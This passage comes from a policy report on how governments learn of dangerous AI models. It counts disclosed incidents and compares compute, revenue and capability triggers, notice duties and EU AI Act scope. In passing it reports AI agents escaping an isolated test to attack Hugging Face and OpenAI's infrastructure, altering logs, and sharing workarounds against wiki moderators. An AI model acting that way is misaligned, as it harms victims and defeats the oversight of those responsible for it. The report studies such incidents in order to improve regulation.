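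OpenAI limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that the investigators depend on OpenAI, which can refuse them access next time. Both criticisms seem right, although the investigators still published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI has examined the missed warnings in comparable depth, so the public account of them relies mainly on the company's own report.

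METR has since called for deeper investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review of its own incidents by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

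### Counting the cases, and what the count misses

Four of the seven cases first became known outside the company because the developer disclosed them: Anthropic's three break-ins (counted as one case), the Medicare portal, Meta's incident and the US government websites. A victim revealed the Hugging Face attack, and journalists or independent researchers exposed Google's test and the German wiki. No case is known to have surfaced through a government's own testing or a legally required report, though the wiki case could have surfaced through such a report if OpenAI's report reached the Commission before the press coverage did.

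Voluntary disclosure's record of four out of seven is weaker than it looks because the cases are not independent. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did. OpenAI also reviewed old runs after the attack and found the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI might still have traced the intrusion from its own alert of 19 July. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have announced the intrusion as quickly, or whether Anthropic would have searched its records.

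The count is also skewed because it includes only incidents that somebody found and somebody then revealed, and victims do not reliably detect break-ins. The record shows whether four organisations noticed agents' intrusions into their systems: Hugging Face, the two that Anthropic reached, and Services Australia. Only Hugging Face noticed, which is partly why its case is well known.

Searching the developer's records works better, but only if the search is very large. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. An inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. The inspector would have had to read roughly 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A government that relied on small spot checks would almost certainly have found no problems in Anthropic's tests.

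Developers that search hard for incidents and publish what they find will also look worse than developers that do neither. OpenAI and Anthropic account for five of the seven cases, but that count doesn't show whether their agents misbehaved more often or whether the two companies looked harder or faced closer scrutiny.

The most troubling gap for catastrophic risk concerns agents that hide what they do. When the German wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others. In the Hugging Face case, agents tried to alter logs. People found evidence of these attempts, but an agent that hid its actions better would be more dangerous and less likely to appear in the table below.

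| Case | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the developer knew | When and how a government heard | When the public heard | First surfaced through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July; warning signs from May | European Commission, 20 or 21 July, directly from OpenAI | 16 July (break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Victim |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a search of old test runs | 23–24 July | European Commission, 23–30 July, directly from Anthropic | 30 July | Developer |
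| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September, by email to a public inbox | 24 September | Developer |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | Spring, for about two months | Independent researchers; OpenAI staff possibly earlier | Disputed | European Commission, by 7 September, in an incident report | By 7 September | Researchers and press |
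| Google model and three companies | May | Not established | Not established | Not established | September | Press |
| Meta model | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | August | Developer |
| OpenAI agents and US government websites | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | September | Developer |

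## Which developers must disclose: compute, revenue and capability triggers

Thousands of companies build or adapt AI models, but very few of them could contribute to a catastrophe. A disclosure law therefore needs a trigger, which is a test that decides which developers or models the law covers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how a trigger can be too narrow, leaving a dangerous model outside the law, or too broad, making developers of harmless models pay for risk plans, audits and reports.

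For tail risk, missing a dangerous model is usually worse than spending money on an unneeded report, because people may die. But a very broad trigger produces more documents than a small agency can read. It makes sense to set a low threshold for a cheap duty, such as a short notice, and a higher one for an expensive duty, such as a yearly audit.

The European Union and three American states have chosen these thresholds:

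| Law | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | Can bring a model in below the compute line, or take one out above it |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million | Not part of the trigger |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million | Not part of the trigger |
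| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million | Not part of the trigger |

The three states' numbers match partly because New York adopted California's wording in March 2026. New York's original act also had a minimum of 100 million dollars in computing costs and covered some models below the compute threshold, but the state dropped both provisions. A bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, uses the same compute threshold.

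### Estimating training compute

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

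Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the company's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than two-fifths of the one used in California and New York. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but neither state's law classifies it as a frontier model.

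Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the parameters into groups and uses only a few of the groups for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. Take a model with 49 billion active parameters and assume that its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This model falls below both thresholds, even if it has more than a trillion parameters in total. Its developer would have to train it on about 34 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 340 trillion to reach California's.

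Anyone can do this arithmetic if the developer publishes N and D. Otherwise, outsiders have to guess, and an error of a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Why legislators chose compute

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had reached it at the time. The first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The research organisation Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

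*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute as a rough proxy meant to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. No experiment has shown that models become dangerous at that level.

Compute has practical advantages as a proxy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and that it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, when there is no model to test yet.

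Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position. It calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", further removed from risk than capabilities are, but useful because it is relatively easy to measure. On this view, exceeding a compute threshold does not show that a model is dangerous.

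### What counts towards the total

The formula covers a single pass over a fixed set of data, but developers now do much more training than that. According to the unofficial text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that post-training had grown from about 1 per cent of training compute to between 10 and 20 per cent, and that many observers expected it to grow further. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training would cross California's threshold if post-training made up 15 per cent of its total training compute.

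Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, is harder to classify. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that the total includes the computing used to generate it. California's definition doesn't mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, whether a failed experiment counts if it left the model no better, and whether all the computing that customers use becomes training if a model keeps learning after release. Two states with identical thresholds could answer these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to choose the answers that keep it below.

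Distillation creates a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that it writes five trillion tokens for a student with 49 billion active parameters. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the total for the student is:

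- Generating the data: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The sum is about 5.5 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold, so counting synthetic data is not enough to cover the student. The law would also have to count the compute used to train the teacher, or name distilled models separately. New York's original act did name them, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision.

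A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model will usually be exempt too. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the threshold. This wording seems to exclude a start-up that downloads a very large model and modifies it with little computing power. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers either, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The exemption is reasonable for most such companies, but it also covers someone who removes the safeguards from a powerful model.

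### What depends on revenue

In the state laws, revenue matters only for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. Such a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than 500 million dollars in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner.

Most of the information about catastrophic risk comes from duties that apply only to large developers. In California the division is as follows:

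| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each model on release | Yes | |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments on release | | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | | Yes |

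Every frontier developer must publish some basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, any general restrictions on use, and the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. A smaller developer could comply fully without telling anyone whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

Illinois also reserves many of its heavier duties for large developers, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. One of these, the duty to have a safety framework, starts on 1 January 2028, after the act takes effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

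The revenue threshold was a political compromise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that legislators had raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The legislators also excluded models below the compute threshold.

A well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing is the hard case for a revenue trigger. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for two dollars an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million chip-hours and costs around 140 million dollars. The chip speed and rental price are illustrative assumptions, and staff and failed experiments would add to the cost. A laboratory with a few billion dollars from investors could afford several such runs before it had any customers.

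Under SB 53 this laboratory would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Investors' money doesn't count as revenue, and an investor's own revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory. The laboratory would not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries about internal use. If it never released its model, it would not have to publish the basic facts either. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but that report might be how the state first learned that the laboratory had a frontier model.

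The revenue test also applies with a delay. A company that earned nothing in 2026 and two billion dollars in 2027 would become a large developer only in 2028.

The cost of writing and maintaining a safety framework is a fair argument for exempting small companies, but it doesn't apply to a laboratory that can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which can also pay for people to assess the result. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's unreleased models are, because it mainly reflects how many customers the developer has.

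### Designating a model by its capabilities

The EU can also cover a model below its compute threshold. Third Way, an American think tank, notes that European authorities may designate such a model as systemically risky, case by case, because of its capabilities. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training, or an estimate of its cost, time or energy use;
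- the types of input and output;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can also ask to leave the category by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

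A capability trigger seems circular. The law is supposed to help a government find out what a model can do, but officials have to know this before the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a trigger, like a duty to disclose without a duty to test, would reward developers for not testing what their models can do. They also expect some dangerous properties to emerge during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure.

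This is a serious problem for a law that relies on capability alone, but less so for one that uses compute first. Developers know their planned compute in advance, so the law can require all those above a threshold to test their models, and base any further duties on the results. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, recommends roughly this combination, with compute as the initial filter and capability evaluations as a complement.

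The EU's presumption also gives developers above the threshold the right incentive. A developer stays covered unless it can produce evidence that its model is less capable, so it gains nothing by not knowing what the model can do. Below the threshold, a developer can benefit from not knowing, because the Commission has to find the evidence itself. The Commission can use published benchmark scores and user numbers, and it can test a released model, but it has none of these options for a model that exists only on the developer's servers.

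The cyber-only trigger in the American executive order has the same weakness, because somebody first has to show the National Security Agency a model or tell it what the model can do.

### Efficiency gains and heavy computation at use time

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate at identifying powerful models as developers learn to build them with less compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would take a tenth as much after just under four and a half years. If efficiency doubled every eight months, this would take just over two years. The law would then miss new models as powerful as those it was written for, while still covering older, less efficient ones.

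Legislators could use "effective compute", which adjusts total training compute for the efficiency of the developer's methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* considers this as one alternative. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods twice as efficient as the reference methods, would count as 10^26 FLOP. But the authority would have to know how efficient the developer's methods were, and developers guard this information closely.

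Changing the numerical threshold is simpler. The European Commission can amend its thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the AI Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers were covered, but legislators removed that power. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument for flexible duties, but it also counts against a trigger that only a new statute can change.

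Even a perfect count of training compute leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that "thinks" before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, although its training probably took well under 10^26 operations. A developer can therefore improve a model's performance without further training.

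Running a model can use as much compute as training one. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 10^17 FLOP to work through a task of one million tokens. A billion such tasks would use about 10^26 FLOP, as much as a training run at California's threshold, but none of it would count as training. Developers can also run many copies together, as in the Hugging Face attack, and the combined system may be dangerous even if the underlying model is small.

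*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulators get less warning when progress comes from sources other than larger pre-training runs. When those runs were the main source of progress, regulators could see who was scaling up by following the demand for chips and energy, and could predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

Revenue and capability triggers avoid some of these difficulties. More efficient training doesn't reduce a company's revenue, but under the state laws a company with high revenue still has no duties if it has no model above 10^26 operations. An evaluation can measure what a model does with a lot of compute at inference, provided that the evaluators have as much compute to use as an attacker or the developer.

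### Internal models and foreign open-weight models

California's compute trigger covers even models that a company never releases, because a person becomes a frontier developer by starting to train a frontier model. What the state then learns depends on the developer's other duties. The most useful of these, submitting a summary of internal risk assessments, applies only to large developers.

The trigger also applies to each model separately. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models but only encourages reports about other models. If the unreleased research model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would not have had to report what the model did, regardless of the company's size. A company with dozens of experimental models could have a small, dangerous one that it never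 has to mention in a report.

Crowell & Moring observe that the state laws cover any developer, including a foreign one, whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. Enforcement is harder when the developer has no staff or assets in the United States, and harder still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The American companies that host or adapt the weights are generally not frontier developers, so the only company required to report may be a foreign one that a state cannot easily reach.

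The compute threshold is also likely to miss some of these models, since a capable mixture-of-experts model can fall well below 10^26. The revenue test gives uneven results. A developer inside a large group such as Alibaba counts as large because its affiliates' revenue is included, while an independent start-up with an equally capable model may not. (China's filing duty depends on influence over public opinion instead.)

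Capability is the best trigger for open-weight models, because a government can download the weights and test them without permission. It can test the finished model with its safeguards removed, which the developer of a closed model might refuse to allow. But by then everyone else can download the weights too, so the government can use the results to prepare its defences but gets no warning before release.

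### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies rather than particular models. (Ball later worked in the White House and then joined OpenAI.) Their sample text covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could use compute spending instead.

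One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models is that they resemble banks. Much of financial regulation applies to the institution because a bank's products change constantly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine hardly changes after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the product itself. Frontier developers change their models often and combine them with tools, and some of their risks don't come from any one model. For example, a thief might steal the secret of a new training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A capable agent with no knowledge of biology could also become dangerous when the company connects it to a weaker model that has such knowledge.

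Applying disclosure rules to the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, so someone has to decide whether an update qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything they are training, storing or using. Developers would also report between these dates when they made a major decision likely to increase capabilities or risks.

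A spending trigger would cover a laboratory with no revenue and work on small internal models, and it would still cover a large developer whose models became more efficient. Companies could try to divide their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms.

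Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about dangerous capabilities that spread to many developers with smaller budgets. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a billion-dollar threshold would miss most of them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. Their proposal would also miss a foreign laboratory that achieved a great deal on a small budget. Compute and capability triggers are therefore still useful alongside a spending trigger. The best design would probably cover any developer that either spends above one threshold or trains a model above another, and let a government body add models that prove dangerous below both.

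Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a related hybrid, in which one large training run brings the whole company under the law. SB 53 does this only in part. Training a single model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, but the duties that follow still mainly concern its frontier models. Requiring incident reports for every model the company runs would close that gap without changing any threshold.

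Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend changes that would make the definition of a large developer fit "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors is well resourced even if it has no revenue, so the department already has a reason to reconsider the revenue test.

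## Notice of training runs and of models not yet released

A developer gives notice when it tells a government that it is training a model, or that an unreleased model exists. The notice does not have to describe what the model can do, so officials might learn that a company began a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in March, but not whether the model can break into computers.

Even this limited information changes what a government can infer. Grossman's buyers could see that a box of apples was for sale, but a government that has had no notice can't tell a developer with nothing to report from one with a dangerous model that no outsider knows about.

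### The American reporting order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as broadly trained models that could perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The EU and the three American states have no separate threshold for biological models.

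According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report on an ongoing basis:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, including tests of help with biological weapons, of hacking and of self-replication.

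The order therefore went beyond notice, because test results give information about a model's dangers. Its security questions also covered a risk that begins before release, since a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security used this power on 26 January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter on what they had done in that quarter and planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the criteria would have to file seven quarterly reports with nothing new before it could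 stop. The bureau promised to keep the information confidential. Companies would also have to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

The six-month forecast was the part of the proposal most useful for early warning. The order required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, sustaining 40 per cent of its maximum, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A quarterly report on past activity could arrive after such a run had ended, whereas a report on plans would usually arrive before it began.

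The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that Biden had no statutory authority for parts of the order, because earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply and production crises. The bureau cited the Act's power to obtain information for studies of the industrial base, and said the government needed to know which models were reliable enough for defence equipment and what adversaries might do with them. A survey of AI companies seems to fit the Act's wording fairly well, but a permanent requirement to report on whether models can replicate themselves is harder to justify as a study of industry.

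President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when the quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The Commerce Department kept whatever the survey had produced but lost the instruction to collect more, and information about planned training runs goes out of date within months. In his own 2026 order, Trump asks developers to participate voluntarily. A later president could make reports compulsory again without a new statute if the Defense Production Act remains in force, but an executive order is evidently an unreliable basis for a reporting channel that needs to last for years.

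### Two weeks' notice in the European Union

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means an estimate of its training compute, but it does not have to include test results. The developer may add arguments that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

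The words "will meet" matter because developers reserve chips long before they use them. Suppose a company commits on 1 March to a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold, and plans to release the model in September. It would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, which would give officials about six months to prepare questions and find testers. A developer that crossed the threshold unexpectedly, through extra post-training, would have two weeks after finding out to notify the Commission, and the model might be nearly finished by then.

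This lead time depends on the developer intending to put the model on the European market. It is disputed whether the Act covers a model that the company plans to keep for itself, and the dispute affects more than Article 52.

### Registration in New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that large frontier developers would have to register with the state, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The state opened its registration portal in November and set a deadline of 1 January 2027. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme.

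Each company files a disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the reported facts change materially, according to National Law Review's guide to the act. Developers also pay the state a levy, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* notes.

Only a developer that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, has to register. Officials can therefore infer from an entry that the company has at least one such model or is training one, but a registered company does not have to register again for each new run. The register also omits a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue, because it is not a "large" developer.

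A company that fails to file, or files false information, can face a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day after a hearing. That is 365,000 dollars a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The Paypers reported that the state may also take enforcement action against companies that do not register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. The low penalty probably matters little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are too well known to escape notice. It would matter more for a company with something to hide and few customers in the state.

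### Summaries of risks from internal use

California and New York also require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries go beyond notice because they address risk, but a state may also first learn of an unreleased model from one.

Developers in California send their summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office in writing. In New York, developers must agree any alternative schedule with DIGIT. The default deadline there is 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary of an assessment completed on 1 January could arrive as late as 30 April.

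The Hugging Face attack shows how slow quarterly summaries can be. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May and June 2026. If New York's law had already applied, and if OpenAI had recognised those signs and assessed them promptly, the summary would have been due by 30 July, after the agents' attack of 11 to 13 July. A summary of the events of 5 July, when responders found that someone had taken control of a software store, would not have been due until 30 October. Quarterly summaries suit slow changes, such as a company giving its models more freedom from one version to the next, but a state that wants to hear in time about a model that is already misbehaving needs a separate duty to report it at once.

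New York's law is also limited to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Once a company offers a model to the public, people in New York will use it. But a Californian company could train a model and use it internally, entirely outside New York, and then argue that the law didn't cover it.

### Duties that begin only at release

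The state laws tie only some of a developer's duties to the release of a model. In New York, a developer must provide its basic report on a model by the time it deploys the model, and a large developer must provide its fuller disclosures about the model's risks by then too. The duties to provide safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risk apply even without a release. California divides the duties in much the same way.

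This arrangement makes sense only if danger grows with the number of users. That is roughly true of misuse by customers, since nobody outside the company can ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon. But the risk of loss of control or theft may peak earlier, while the developer is still finding out what the model can do. A duty that began at release would never have applied to the internal research model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack.

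*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) adds that internal use matters especially for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help. A company would probably do this work internally first. If regulators heard about models only at release, several generations could pass between reports.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

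Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Zhang Ying argues in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the Act's definitions widen this exclusion. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. On this reading, a developer has no duty to document a model, test it, secure it or report its serious incidents until it makes the model available in the EU.

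In October 2026, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Lawyers objected that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, says this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

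The Act's text gives the Commission some support. The exclusion does not cover tests under real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out, and OpenAI's agents were attacking a real company. It would also be odd if the Act covered a minor fault in a released model but not an attack by an unreleased one. However, OpenAI meant its test to be isolated, and the agents escaped. A developer can know in advance whether its model is on the market, but under the Commission's reading it would not learn which law applied until a test had gone wrong. The lawyers' reading seems to fit the wording better, though the Commission's seems closer to what a safety law ought to cover.

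Even if the Commission wins, it will get little early warning. An Act that starts to apply only when a model escapes may require the developer to report the escape, but it can't require notice of the model before then.

The Commission has a more promising argument when a company uses a model internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a general-purpose model falls under the Act once a company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, even if only the company uses it. It accepts that the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but regards that exemption as narrow. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The argument is much stronger for a coding agent that hundreds of engineers use every day than for a research model that ran only in tests.

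The Act's preamble says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could reply that its research tools fit this description. The Commission could answer that a model which writes most of the code for the company's next product is essential to that product. That answer becomes stronger as AI systems do more of the research inside these companies.

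### What a government gains, and what it risks

The main benefit of notice is that it gives a government time to prepare. A government that hears of a model six months before its release can arrange for experts to test it and find the computers they need. If it hears before the training run begins, it can also ask which tests the developer plans and what result would make the developer stop.

With notice, a government also knows whom to ask for information. Kwon and Casper found that the federal bill of 2025 did not provide for this. Once officials have a list of models, they can easily see when a risk report is missing.

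A model's size is very weak evidence of whether it is dangerous. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected to the compute thresholds in the American proposal. If 50 models cross a threshold in a year and each notice contains little besides a compute estimate, the notices won't help officials choose which five to examine. They also won't reveal a small model that is unusually good at designing pathogens.

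A more serious objection is that a file listing every planned training run, the site of each large cluster and the measures that protect the weights would be valuable to rival companies and foreign spies. The government could promise not to publish the file, but someone could still steal it from the government's computers. The simplest remedy is to collect less. A notice could give the developer's name, a contact, the planned compute and the expected dates, while the developer kept the security details on its own premises for officials to inspect. This would preserve nearly all the lead time, and a stolen notice would reveal much less.

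### Checking notices against data centres

A developer could fail to mention a training run, so a government needs another way to find out about it. Executive Order 14110 offered two. It required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The provider would have to identify the customer. If the customer had rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have to pass this information on.

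Cluster reports set an upper limit on how much training a company could have done. The cluster in the earlier example, running at 40 per cent of its maximum for 90 days, performs about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If its owner gave notice of one run of 10^26 operations, officials could ask what the other two-thirds of the computing was for. The owner might truthfully answer that it was used to serve customers. Capacity figures alone can't confirm this, so officials would need logs or an inspection.

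Cloud providers could be better sources, because they bill customers for specific machines and periods and have no obvious reason to hide a customer's training run. A customer that rents thousands of connected chips for two months is probably training something. However, the order's cloud reports covered only foreign customers. And if an American developer trained on its own machines, it would be the only company reporting on them, so the government could only compare the developer's statements with each other. Electricity suppliers and chip sellers could provide independent but less precise figures.

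The order's definition of a cluster also left gaps. It counted only machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them, so a company that spread a run across several smaller sites might not have had to report any of them. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the 2024 proposal raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. This would have exempted clusters with slower networks.

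Cross-checks of this kind work best for the largest runs, which are hard to conceal and which developers have the least reason to deny. The distilled student model in the earlier example, by contrast, needed about 5.5 × 10^24 operations, including those used to generate training data with its teacher model. That is less than 2 per cent of what the cluster performs in 90 days, so officials who looked only at capacity would have no reason to suspect the model existed.

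## Model cards, safety frameworks and risk reports filed with regulators

Once a government knows a model exists, it will want the developer's own assessment of it, which can appear in several kinds of document. A model card (or system card) is public and covers one model at its release. A safety framework commits the company in advance to tests and safeguards for all its models. A report to a regulator can be confidential, so it can include details that would be unsafe to publish.

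Developers published model cards and safety frameworks before any law required them. The EU and three American states have since made parts of this practice compulsory. The EU relies mostly on confidential reports, while the states rely mostly on publication.

### One model in the European Union

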